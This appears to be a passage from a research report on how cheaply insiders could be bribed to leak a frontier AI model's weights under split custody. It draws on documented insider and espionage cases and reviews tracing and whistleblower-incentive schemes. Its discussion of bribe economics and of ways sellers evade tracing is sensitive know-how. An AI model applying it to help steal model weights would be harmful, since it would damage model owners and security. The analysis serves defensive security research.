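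### How much of the gap pay and punishment can close

At q = 0.5, the firm's price was $20 billion and the employee's was $8 million. Another $10 million of unvested stock would raise the employee's price to $18 million, which is still less than a thousandth of the firm's. The host can do more by improving detection. Raising q to 0.9 would take the employee's price to $64 million without the extra stock and to $154 million with it. To reach $64 million at q = 0.5 through pay alone, the host would have to add $56 million to each person's stake, which would cost $14 million per person each year if the added stake paid out every four years.

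These higher prices apply to an employee who stays within reach of the courts. If a buyer can get the employee safely abroad, the price is $14 million even with the extra stock, so one such employee at each of two hosts would cost $28 million. That would deter many criminals, but a government that wanted a frontier model could easily afford it.

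## What insiders have been paid, and why they acted

The bribe prices calculated so far use invented figures for the stakes and the chances of getting caught. Court records, company filings and news reports give real sums, most of them far below $8 million.

### Small bribes and large losses

One of the cheapest bribes on record comes from Brazil, where C&M Software connects smaller banks to the central bank's payment systems. According to São Paulo police, an IT employee there sold his login for 5,000 reais and later took another 10,000 to run commands for the buyers, about $2,800 in total. On June 30, 2025, the buyers used his access to take 541 million reais, about $100 million, from a C&M client called BMP. The missing money exposed the theft within hours. Police arrested the employee the same week and said he had confessed.

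From 2012 to 2017, Muhammad Fahd paid staff at an AT&T call centre near Seattle to unlock about 1.9 million phones, so that customers could leave AT&T without paying off their handsets. The employees first unlocked the phones by hand and later installed malware that did it for them. Fahd paid more than $1 million in bribes, including $428,500 to one employee, and AT&T lost about $201 million. AT&T dismissed some of the staff partway through, but others kept the scheme going. Fahd pleaded guilty, and a federal court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2021.

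Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, told US regulators in May 2025 that criminals had paid overseas support agents to copy customers' records. Its monitoring had caught some of the agents earlier, but the full extent emerged when the criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused to pay and estimated that the breach would cost it $180 million to $400 million. A customers' lawsuit alleges that one agent in India received $200 for each photograph of a customer's record. Paying that rate for all 69,461 affected customers would have cost the criminals $13.9 million, about a thirteenth of Coinbase's lowest estimate of its own costs. Indian police arrested a former agent in December 2025.

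Dejan Karabasevic may be the closest match to a bribed AI engineer. He worked in Austria for AMSC, an American maker of wind turbine control systems. In 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese turbine manufacturer and AMSC's largest customer, promised him a contract worth about $1.7 million over several years in return for source code. AMSC's engineers discovered the theft when they found the software running on a turbine in China. An Austrian court jailed Karabasevic, and a US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018.

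| Case | What the buyer got | Payment to insiders | Loss | Loss divided by payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&M Software | A login and help using it | $2,800 | $100 million | About 36,000 |
| AMSC | Source code | $1.7 million promised | Over $550 million | Over 320 |
| AT&T | Unlocked phones | Over $1 million | $201 million | Up to 200 |
| Coinbase | Customer records | Total unknown | $180–400 million | Unknown |

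In the invented example, the firm's price was 2,500 times the employee's, well within the range of these ratios. The bribes also bear little relation to the losses. AMSC lost five to six times as much as BMP, but its engineer was promised about 600 times as much as the C&M employee received. This roughly fits the bribe-price formula, in which the price depends on what the employee could lose and not on what anyone else could lose.

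Two of the cases complicate the argument for trusting firms. The loss from the C&M employee's theft fell first on BMP, not on C&M, which had hired and supervised him. In the AMSC case, Sinovel, itself a firm, arranged the theft. Its fine and restitution came to $59 million, about a ninth of the loss the court attributed to it. A host firm's own loss from a leak could likewise be much smaller than the harm the leak causes.

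### The odds employees think they face

Leaving moral objections aside, an employee should accept a bribe B only if they believe their chance of getting caught is below B/(B + S), where S is what they would lose if caught. Suppose the C&M employee had $50,000 to lose. A bribe of $2,800 would then make sense only if he put his chance of getting caught below about 5 percent. He may have misjudged the odds badly, or never worked them out. He may also have thought, when he took the first 5,000 reais, that the buyers would ask for nothing more.

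AT&T's best-paid insider received $428,500. For that amount, someone with $100,000 to lose would come out ahead on average even with an 80 percent chance of getting caught.

The price of a bribe therefore depends on how likely the employee thinks they are to be caught. A host that quietly improves its logs may catch more thieves, but it won't raise that price until its staff hear about the improvement.

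### Offers that failed

An accepted bribe shows only that the payment was enough for that employee, who might have taken less. Refused bribes would show what amounts were too low, but companies rarely publish refusals.

Tesla's case is the best-known exception. In 2020 a Russian visitor, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at its Nevada factory $500,000, and later $1 million, to install malware. His associates planned to steal data and demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and agents recorded the later meetings. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty and spent about nine months in custody before the court ordered his release and deportation. The employee either had a price above $1 million or would not have accepted any sum. The case also supports the argument that reporting can defeat a buyer, though a single case doesn't show how often people stay silent.

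The security company CrowdStrike fired an employee in 2025 for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders. Hackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the company's network. CrowdStrike said nobody had breached its systems, and it passed the case to the police. The $25,000 figure is weaker evidence than one from a court, because the hackers benefit if other employees think they pay well.

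Lapsus$, the group behind the Okta breach described earlier, advertised for insiders. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2022 that one of its members had offered staff at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week. Advertised prices are public even when no insider is caught, but nobody knows how many employees responded.

Some attackers offer insiders a commission. In 2025 a person claiming to represent a ransomware gang offered Joe Tidy, a BBC journalist, 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to his work laptop, then raised the offer to 25 percent. Tidy refused and wrote about it. If buyers of model weights paid this way, bribes would grow with the value of the model. Even a 1 percent commission on a model worth $1 billion to the buyer would be $10 million, or $5 million each if split between insiders at two hosts.

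### What spies earned

Spies are a useful comparison because they usually have more to lose than a call-centre worker, and their buyers are governments. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), by Katherine Herbig for the US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), covers 173 Americans who spied since 1947. Among those who began spying after 1990, 80 percent received no payment.

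The unpaid spies include some who wanted money but were arrested by the FBI before any buyer paid them. But Herbig also found that divided loyalties had become a more common motive, as more spies had relatives or other ties abroad. The PERSEREC studies list other motives, including grievances against employers, a wish to please someone, and a desire for excitement or importance. Spies often had several of these motives at once.

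The highest payments reached millions of dollars. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, received about $2.5 million from Moscow between 1985 and 1994, perhaps $6 million in today's money, and got a life sentence. Robert Hanssen of the FBI received about $1.4 million in cash, diamonds and promised deposits over two decades. Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer with the US Navy, tried to sell submarine secrets and received $100,000 in cryptocurrency from FBI agents posing as foreign buyers. He was sentenced to more than 19 years in prison. Ana Montes, a senior US military intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for about 16 years because she opposed American policy, and took little more than expenses.

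Toebbe approached the supposed buyers himself, and about two-thirds of the spies in Herbig's study who began after 1990 also volunteered. Asking employees to report offers gives less protection against volunteers, because their colleagues never receive an offer to report.

However, split custody protects fairly well against volunteers. A volunteer who holds a whole secret can sell it to anybody, but a buyer offered one share still has to recruit someone at the second host or wait for someone there to volunteer.

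Saudi Arabia recruited two insiders at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo managed partnerships with public figures in the Middle East and had access to users' private details. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes. The court ordered him to forfeit $242,000, which covered a luxury watch and $200,000 in payments. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentence. Prosecutors say the second insider, an engineer named Ali Alzabarah, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. Twitter's managers confronted him in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has not stood trial. The damage fell mainly on critics of the Saudi government whose identities and locations were at risk, so there is no dollar figure to compare with the bribes.

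### Three leaks and alleged leaks at AI firms

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about its AI systems to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that while at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

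A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the rest. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

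So the proved offence, subject to the appeal, is theft of trade secrets, and the longer maximum sentence for helping a foreign government no longer applies. Money played a part, but apparently as salary rather than as a bribe. The indictment described an offer from the start-up of about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock, which is not a large salary for a senior AI engineer. The prospect of running a company may have mattered more. Someone with that prospect may also care little about losing their current job, which lowers their stake.

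In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on an investment firm and its funds, which it accused of taking part in or supporting the theft. Sanctions can make stolen technology less profitable for a commercial buyer, but they would probably do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

The second case is unproved. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room where he had no authority to attend meetings. OpenAI staff found the recorder around September 30, with its contents encrypted. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) adds that prosecutors accuse him of photographing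 confidential files and uploading files to Dropbox.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and the complaint does not allege spying. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. Prosecutors left open whether Alfozan wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. The public allegations do not include any payment for recordings.

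They do include help with leaving the country. Prosecutors say that Alfozan, who was arrested on October 9, had planned to fly to Riyadh with his family on October 12. His wife and infant son left without him, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to the prosecutors' account in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If this is true, it resembles the earlier situation in which an insider can escape the courts with a government's help. But families travel home for many reasons, and the tickets do not prove that the Saudi government commissioned the recording.

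The argument over bail shows why it matters who would bear a penalty, since a defendant who flees loses no money if someone else covers the bond. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover the whole bond, whatever the amount. Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would hold even at $10 million and compared it to a blank check, The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports.

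In November the judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" before the court. Alfozan must put up $500,000, and three long-term friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia still give him a reason to leave, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

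Neither case involved the theft of weights, but weights have leaked. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer that had received early access. That explanation involves no bribe, and it means the weights leaked through the staff of another company, even though that company presumably had strong commercial reasons to protect its access to Mistral's models.

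### Ideology, grievance and threats

RAND treats bribery as only one way of recruiting an insider. Recruiters can also exploit ideology and grievances or make threats, and they can hide whom they represent. Fahd, for example, first contacted an AT&T employee under the name Frank Zhang. An employee who would never help a foreign government might accept money from someone who seems to work for a consultancy or a rival firm. This disguise lowers the moral cost c in the bribe-price formula, and it may also lower the employee's estimate of how severely a court would punish them.

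Karabasevic seems to have acted partly out of grievance in the AMSC case, as he was reportedly unhappy after a demotion. Montes acted from conviction. The Northern Bank robbery, described earlier, is the clearest example of insiders acting under threat.

RAND's evidence that these methods exist is stronger than its evidence of how common they are. RAND generally included a method of attack if it found a real example or if enough of its experts vouched for it. Only two of its 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats, which may partly explain why they disagreed about how feasible bribery and coercion are. Nobody appears to have a reliable estimate of how many of a company's employees would respond to each motive.

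A host that relied on pay alone would therefore fail to stop many of these people. Adding $10 million of unvested stock would raise the bribe needed to recruit an employee who wanted money, and might deter one with a mild grievance. It would have done little to stop Montes, who risked decades in prison for almost no pay.

### Pressure on staff and what laboratories have done

Before going public in November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing and summarises a *Financial Times* investigation of how AI companies are responding.

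Companies list many possible dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about pressure is weak evidence that anyone has applied it. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened. It also points to a limit of the bribe-price formula, since someone who takes a job in order to steal never planned a career there and doesn't need a bribe large enough to outweigh losing one.

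According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The company says it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider risk. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

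Vetting should leave fewer people willing to sell, and monitoring should raise q. Locked buildings let fewer people reach anything worth selling, but they protect weights less well than they protect conversations and papers, because staff can reach weights over a network. None of these measures covers a cloud company's administrators unless that company takes similar steps.

OpenAI's recent history also tests the idea that a firm with a lot to lose will protect itself. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that staff had complained to management about security lapses since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some concluded that their leaders cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their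 own work. In August 2026, the executive in charge of a new security effort reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to it, according to one source.

OpenAI answers that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and does not store model weights in the main one. The critics were mostly anonymous, and former employees may have grievances. Still, their account fits a firm that weighs security against speed. A host would face a similar choice whenever a safeguard slowed its service, and it might not choose the safeguard even if it stood to lose a lot.

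### Would an engineer cost millions?

Nobody in the corporate cases above is known to have received even $1 million, though people who argue that employees are the weak point often imagine a buyer paying millions to one engineer. AT&T's best-paid insider received less than $500,000 over five years. Karabasevic's contract promised him more than $1 million, and Tesla's employee turned down $1 million. A government did pay millions to Ames, one of the spies, but for years of secrets from inside the CIA.

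These sums suggest that paying one employee at each of two hosts might cost a buyer far less than the $16 million assumed earlier. Twice the C&M payment is under $6,000, twice the largest AT&T payment is $857,000, and twice Karabasevic's contract is $3.4 million.

The lower figures may understate what it would take to bribe someone with access to a frontier model's weights. Most of the corporate insiders were junior or modestly paid, and an engineer with several million dollars of unvested stock has much more to lose. Their tasks were also easier. Selling a login takes minutes and photographing a customer's record takes seconds, while exporting a share of the weights could mean moving terabytes past an outbound limit and getting a second person's approval.

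But a buyer could pay a contractor or data-centre technician instead of the engineer. If either can reach a readable share, the payments in the AT&T and Coinbase cases are a better guide to the price than an AI researcher's pay.

The sample is also biased because it includes only people who were caught or whose dealings became public, and they may have been more careless than average or accepted less money. Undiscovered insiders could have received more, because a well-funded buyer can afford both larger payments and better concealment. Counting refusals would also raise the estimate. If 20 employees quietly turned down $1 million for each one who accepted $25,000, the public record would greatly understate the typical employee's price. But the cheapest willing person sets the price, so a sample full of cheap insiders is less misleading here than it would be for estimating employees' general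 honesty.

None of the cases involved a secret-shared model. Fahd bribed several people at AT&T, and Saudi Arabia recruited two at Twitter, but each group worked for a single company. Lapsus$ advertised to staff at three phone companies at once, but an insider at any one would have been useful. No buyer in these cases collected matching pieces of a secret from two rival firms.

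## Whether a leak would be found out and traced to a person

The firm's price, the employee's price and the stake needed to refuse a bribe all depend on the detection probability q, which has so far been an assumed number. In practice, q is the product of the chances that somebody notices the weights have leaked, then works out which host's share was involved, and then works out which of that host's employees copied it.

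Whether anyone notices a leak depends largely on how the buyer uses what was stolen. The C&M theft came to light because money was missing from BMP, and AMSC's engineers found their own software running on a Chinese turbine. Someone who publishes stolen weights or sells access to them also risks discovery, but a government that runs a stolen model on its own machines may never show it to anyone.

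Cryptographers have therefore looked for ways to ensure that a leak leaves evidence, and economists have studied how to get people who know about wrongdoing to report it.

### Making colluders incriminate each other

In the scheme by Dziembowski and colleagues, colluders create evidence when they rebuild the secret. With two hosts, each picks a long random number and the owner picks a short one. In a joint computation, the three combine the hosts' numbers, attach the owner's number and run the result through a hash function, which produces a fingerprint that nobody can reverse. A judge keeps the fingerprint. The judge could be a program on a blockchain that also holds a deposit from each host. The owner then encrypts the secret with a key that depends on the short number and gives both hosts the encrypted file.

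To decrypt the file, somebody has to find the short number by trial and error. If it is 40 bits long, this takes about 550 billion hashes on average. A single fast machine can do that, but only with the hosts' combined number. The hosts could try to run the search as a joint computation that reveals nothing to either of them, but Dziembowski and colleagues assume that this much hashing would be too slow that way. One host therefore has to learn the combined number, which it could not know unless the other had colluded. That host can give the number as evidence to the judge, who checks it with one hash and takes the other host's deposit. The owner can't frame an honest host because it never learns that host's random number. The full scheme repeats the puzzle many times so that a lucky guess isn't enough.

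This scheme would be hard to use for a model in service. Hosts that run a model on shares have to compute jointly on the weights without rebuilding them, and the scheme works by making such computation impractical. The evidence also becomes meaningless once the hosts have legitimately rebuilt the secret. The scheme would be better suited to a backup that nobody is supposed to open than to a key that the hosts rebuild at every startup.

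It also gives little protection against an outside buyer who bribes one employee at each host, because the buyer would hold the evidence but have no reason to use it.

Gong, Kate and colleagues, in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, make no assumption about how the hosts collude, and rely instead on a race to report. The first host to prove that it knows something substantial about the secret wins a reward W, and every other host pays a penalty D. A host that escapes the penalty also earns a fee f. Suppose that the secret is worth V to each colluder. The slower of two colluding hosts has at most an even chance of winning the race, so it can expect no more than

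V + ½(W + f) − ½D.

If it stays honest, it gets f. Colluding is therefore a bad idea for the slower host when

½(D + f − W) > V.

The owner pays the fees, and with two hosts each fee has to exceed the reward, or the owner could profit by helping one host fake a report. A penalty of 2V, where V is the value of the weights to each host, is then always enough to deter collusion. If the weights are worth $1 billion to each host, a $2 billion penalty is enough even if no outsider would ever have noticed the collusion.

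A host might also learn the weights from a leak at the owner's end and falsely accuse the other host. To discourage this, the owner can share a random decoy alongside the real secret, in shuffled order, and require anyone who reports a leak to say which shares they used. A false accuser would pick the wrong ones half the time and then pay the penalty.

With two-of-three sharing, the rule punishes a third host that did nothing, because any two of the three could have colluded. Gong and colleagues prove that no effective rule can avoid such mistakes under ordinary threshold sharing. They instead restrict which groups can rebuild the secret. For example, seven hosts can form seven groups of three such that any two hosts belong to exactly one group, so if two colluders report, they reveal the third. In this example, the deterrent works only if every host acts rationally.

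The race also depends on the assumption that no outsider, such as a government, is offering unlimited sums. Even with a modest bribe, the race would probably never start, because two bribed employees who each send the buyer a file do not learn the weights, so neither can prove that they know them. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study more generally when colluders can produce cryptographic proof against each other, but in their work too, the evidence has to come from a colluder.

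### Tracing a share to the host that sold it

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, by Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, starts from an imagined outside buyer who advertises $100 for each share and promises the sellers that nobody will be able to prove anything against them. The sellers may disguise or encrypt their shares before handing them over, and the buyer has a program, called a reconstruction box, that recovers the secret from the disguised shares.

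With ordinary secret sharing, a leaked share doesn't prove that its host sold it, because the owner created every share and could have made the leaked copy. In a traceable scheme, each share has two parts. Only the host knows the first part, which protects the host from false accusations. The second part hides a secret known only to the owner, which lets the owner trace a leak. A tracing procedure identifies a host and produces evidence for a judge.

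To trace a leak, the owner must obtain both the reconstruction box and the shares the hosts submitted. This might happen if the buyer is secretly working for the owner, resells the material or is arrested. Without the submitted shares, Goyal and colleagues write, "there is no hope of identifying a traitor". Their construction also needs a threshold of at least four, so it doesn't cover two-of-two custody.

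*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) shows how to trace a leak using only a box that contains some shares, but too few to rebuild the secret, and outputs the secret when a customer supplies the rest. The owner can test the box with made-up shares. In the earlier construction, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose host A's point lies 2 units to the right of the axis at a height of 11, and is hidden in the box. If the owner feeds in a point 1 unit to the right at a height of 5, the line crosses the axis at −1. If the owner raises that point to a height of 6, the line crosses at 1, so raising the test point by 1 raises the answer by 2. If the hidden point were 3 units to the right, the answer would rise by only 1.5. The owner can therefore work out where the hidden point lies, and so which host it belongs to.

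These shares are twice as large as the secret, which would mean 16 terabytes instead of 8 for the trillion-parameter model described earlier. Tracing speed looks manageable, at least for small secrets such as keys. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports tracing times from 0.23 seconds with 32 parties to 78 seconds with 256, although it assumes a box that always works perfectly.

Sellers can also design boxes to resist tracing. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, show that sellers can easily build boxes that defeat the guarantees of all earlier schemes, and they offer stronger guarantees. Bormet, Faust and Othman (2026), in *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited*, found a similar gap in methods for tracing leaked decryption keys. Those methods fail if the buyer is one of the key holders. An owner who split only the decryption key among several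 firms would have to consider that the buyer might be one of those firms.

A buyer who obtains both shares can rebuild the weights without a box. The rebuilt weights contain no trace of the shares that produced them. For example, if shares are combined by adding them and keeping only the last digit, 4 and 3 give 7, and so do 9 and 8. Tracing therefore works best on a share that hasn't yet been combined with another. Under two-of-three sharing, an owner who finds only a complete copy of the weights can't tell which two hosts were involved.

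### From the firm to the employee

All of these schemes identify whoever holds a share, and in split custody that is a firm. If 50 people at host A can reach its share, they can all copy the same file, and a successful trace will show only that the file came from host A. Finding the employee still depends on the host's own logs.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that somebody notices a leak, a 50 percent chance that the evidence then identifies the host, and a 50 percent chance that the host's logs then identify the employee. With the same illustrative stakes and moral cost as before, better evidence would change the prices as follows:

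| Quality of evidence | Firm's q | Firm's price | Employee's q | Employee's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.3 | $8.6 billion | 0.15 | $2.2 million |
| Always identifies the host | 0.6 | $30 billion | 0.3 | $4 million |
| Always identifies the host and the employee | 0.6 | $30 billion | 0.6 | $11.5 million |

Perfect cryptographic tracing would add more than $21 billion to the firm's price but less than $2 million to the employee's. Tracing would still help indirectly, because a host that expects an owner to trace leaks has more reason to control its staff.

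Changing the shares regularly could narrow the search inside the host. If the hosts refresh their shares daily and keep a fingerprint of each day's version, investigators who recover a share can tell which day's version somebody copied. That might reduce the suspects from 50 people to the ten who had access that day. But ten suspects are still too many for a conviction, and the method fails if investigators recover only the complete weights.

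### Paying people inside a cartel to talk

People who know about a leak can name the person responsible without any cryptography. *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) studies price-fixing, in which rival firms secretly agree to keep prices high. It argues that an authority can exploit the different interests of a firm and its employees by paying employees to report the price-fixing.

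In an invented example that fits their model, each of two firms earns $10 million a year if they compete, $26 million if they collude, and $44 million in a year when it undercuts a partner that is still colluding. Each year there is a 10 percent chance of an audit, which always finds the evidence and leads to a $40 million fine for each firm. Each firm's expected fine is therefore $4 million a year. A dollar due next year is worth 90 cents today, so the discount factor d is 0.9.

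Colluding earns a firm $12 million a year more than competing, after the expected fine. A firm that undercuts its partner gains $18 million at once but ends the cartel, and the later years of collusion would have been worth 12 × d/(1 − d) = $108 million today. Staying in the cartel is therefore worth $90 million more than undercutting. A firm that reports the cartel itself also avoids the expected fine, pF = $4 million, where p is the audit probability and F is the fine. If R is the smallest reward that would make a firm report, then R + pF = $90 million, so R is $86 million.

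Now suppose that the authority offers a bounty B to employees who report, and that n employees at each firm know about the cartel. Any of them could claim the bounty, so the firm has to pay every one of them B to stay quiet, even if the authority would pay only the first to come forward. If employees stay for just one year, the firm has to pay a new group every year, and collusion lasts only if

dB/(1 − d) ≤ (R + pF)/n.

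With ten informed employees, this becomes 9B ≤ $9 million, so any bounty above $1 million breaks the cartel. At exactly $1 million, silence costs each firm $10 million a year, which cuts the yearly advantage of colluding from $12 million to $2 million. The later years are then worth $18 million, the same as the firm's gain from undercutting. With 50 informed employees, any bounty above $200,000 would break the cartel.

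The result is different if employees stay for life. The firm can then pay each of them $100,000 a year for as long as they keep quiet, which is worth $1 million today. If the firm undercuts its partner and ends the cartel, it has to pay each employee the full $1 million at once, because no later payments will keep them quiet. The cost is the same either way, so the bounty makes the cartel less profitable but no easier to break.

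For lifetime employees, bounties affect the cartel's stability only if the authority also offers leniency to firms. A firm can then undercut its partner, report the cartel, avoid the fine and stop paying for silence. In the example, any bounty above R/n, or $8.6 million, breaks the cartel.

Staff turnover also makes employees' silence more expensive, because the firm has to pay off each departing employee in full. With a $1 million bounty, keeping one lifetime employee quiet costs $1 million in today's money, but if a new person fills the post every three years, keeping them all quiet costs about $3.7 million. An owner could make a plot by managers more expensive to hide by requiring its hosts to rotate sensitive jobs.

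### A plot by managers and a lone leak

Two hosts need to pool their shares only once, whereas a cartel has to hold together year after year, so some of the model doesn't carry over. The cost of keeping employees silent still applies, and it could be higher for a host, because evidence in the model disappears after a year, while an engineer could keep an order to export a share for decades. Aubert and colleagues point out that a bounty gives employees a reason to keep such evidence.

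Suppose 50 people at a host know that its managers plan to pool its share, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting the plan whatever the firm pays them. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 63.6 percent. If q would otherwise be 0.01, this raises it to about 0.64 and the firm's price from about $200 million to about $35 billion.

An employee who copies a share alone has no colleagues who know about it, so at q = 0.01 this employee's price stays at $1.1 million. Employees' interests differ from their firm's, which lets an outsider buy a share from one of them but also makes it hard for managers to sell the share in secret. The threat of whistleblowers therefore supports the non-collusion assumption mainly against deals between companies, where the assumption was already fairly safe.

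Bounties widen this difference. The US False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government part of the money recovered. An owner could similarly promise 1 percent of a $20 billion contractual penalty, or $200 million, to anyone who exposes a plot by a host's managers. Buying the silence of 50 people would then cost the host $10 billion. But the bounty might tempt an employee to leak the share and blame the managers, so the owner would have to require evidence that the managers had ordered the leak.

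When access requires approval from more than one person, a lone leaker faces some of the same difficulty as managers. The leaker has to deceive a colleague or buy their silence, and a reward for reporting raises the price of that silence.

### Rewards for reporting an offer

Employees who have turned the buyer down are the people most likely to know about a planned leak. Paying them to report the offer lowers the buyer's chance of success, which is a/(a + r) in the earlier calculation, but it also has drawbacks.

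Employees might invent offers to collect the reward. Aubert and colleagues consider the same problem in false accusations of price-fixing, and suggest fining anyone whose report fails. The fine can also discourage true reports, because investigators sometimes disbelieve them. Suppose a host pays $1 million for a report it believes and fines the employee $200,000 for one it doesn't. If investigators believe 80 percent of true reports and 10 percent of false ones, a true report is worth $760,000 on average and a false one loses $80,000. With that reward, employees would gain on average from true reports and lose from false ones under any fine between about $111,000 and $4 million. In the cartel model, a reward and fine with this effect always exist if the chance of disbelieving a true report and the chance of believing a false one add up to less than 100 percent.

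A host probably shouldn't fine employees for honest mistakes in their reports. Many approaches are ambiguous at first, and an employee who is unsure whether a consultant is a spy might keep quiet to avoid a $200,000 fine. The host would lose fewer of these early warnings if it paid only for reports that investigators can confirm and punished only proven lies.

Rewards can also damage trust. Aubert and colleagues mention critics' worries that employees will spend working hours hunting for evidence and that suspicion will destroy team spirit. They would also bar lawyers and compliance staff from collecting rewards, because a firm must be able to confide in them. Rewards for reporting an outsider's offer should do less harm than rewards for accusing colleagues.

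A host could also make fake offers itself, as the FBI did when its agents posed as foreign buyers for Jonathan Toebbe's submarine secrets. If nine out of ten offers were tests, an employee who accepted one would have at least a 90 percent chance of getting caught (q = 0.9), even if the host's logs were useless. With the earlier $6 million stake, that raises the bribe price to $64 million. Real offers are presumably rare, so a host might need few tests to reach that proportion. But an employee caught in a test has leaked nothing and may face only dismissal, which lowers the stake. A real buyer could also prove it was genuine by paying a large sum in advance. Honest employees may resent an employer that tries to trap them.

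### Leniency when the employee has harmed the firm

Reducing the penalty for people who confess can also reveal a leak. Cartel leniency programmes deal with acts that profit the firm, but Angelucci and Han study acts that harm the employer, as a leaked share would. They find that an employee who confesses should get full amnesty if the employee doesn't mind risk, and that the employer should get a partial reduction in its penalty. The employer then has a reason to encourage confessions but still pays enough to want to prevent the act.

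Split custody makes an early confession unusually valuable. If an employee at host A sells its share but confesses before the buyer gets host B's, the hosts can refresh both shares and make the stolen one useless. Angelucci and Han assume that a confession doesn't make an accident less likely, and note that if it did, the case for leniency could only be stronger. The owner would want amnesty to end once the buyer has both shares. It would also want amnesty to require giving up the bribe, since otherwise an employee could sell the share, confess and keep the money.

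They recommend different treatment when the employer reports the employee. The firm should still get a partial reduction, but the employee should face the full punishment, so that employees have more to fear from their employer's monitoring. Existing corporate programmes in the United States and Europe often protect employees as well as the firm.

Whether a host reports a leak depends heavily on how much reporting reduces its penalty. Suppose it discovers a leak that outsiders have a 50 percent chance of tracing to it, and the contractual penalty is $20 billion. Keeping quiet costs it $10 billion on average, so it will report the leak only if the reduced penalty is below $10 billion. If outsiders have only a 10 percent chance of tracing the leak, the reduced penalty has to be below $2 billion. An owner with little ability to trace leaks itself therefore has to forgive most of the penalty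 to get the host to report them.

Angelucci and Han's model also relies on a visible accident that points to one firm, such as a patient's unexpected death at a particular hospital, so the authority knows where to investigate if nobody confesses. Secretly copying a share of the weights may produce no such event, and a complete copy, if found, points to at least two firms. An employee who expects the buyer to keep the weights hidden has little reason to confess, even for full amnesty, because they would be giving up the bribe to avoid a punishment they would probably never face.
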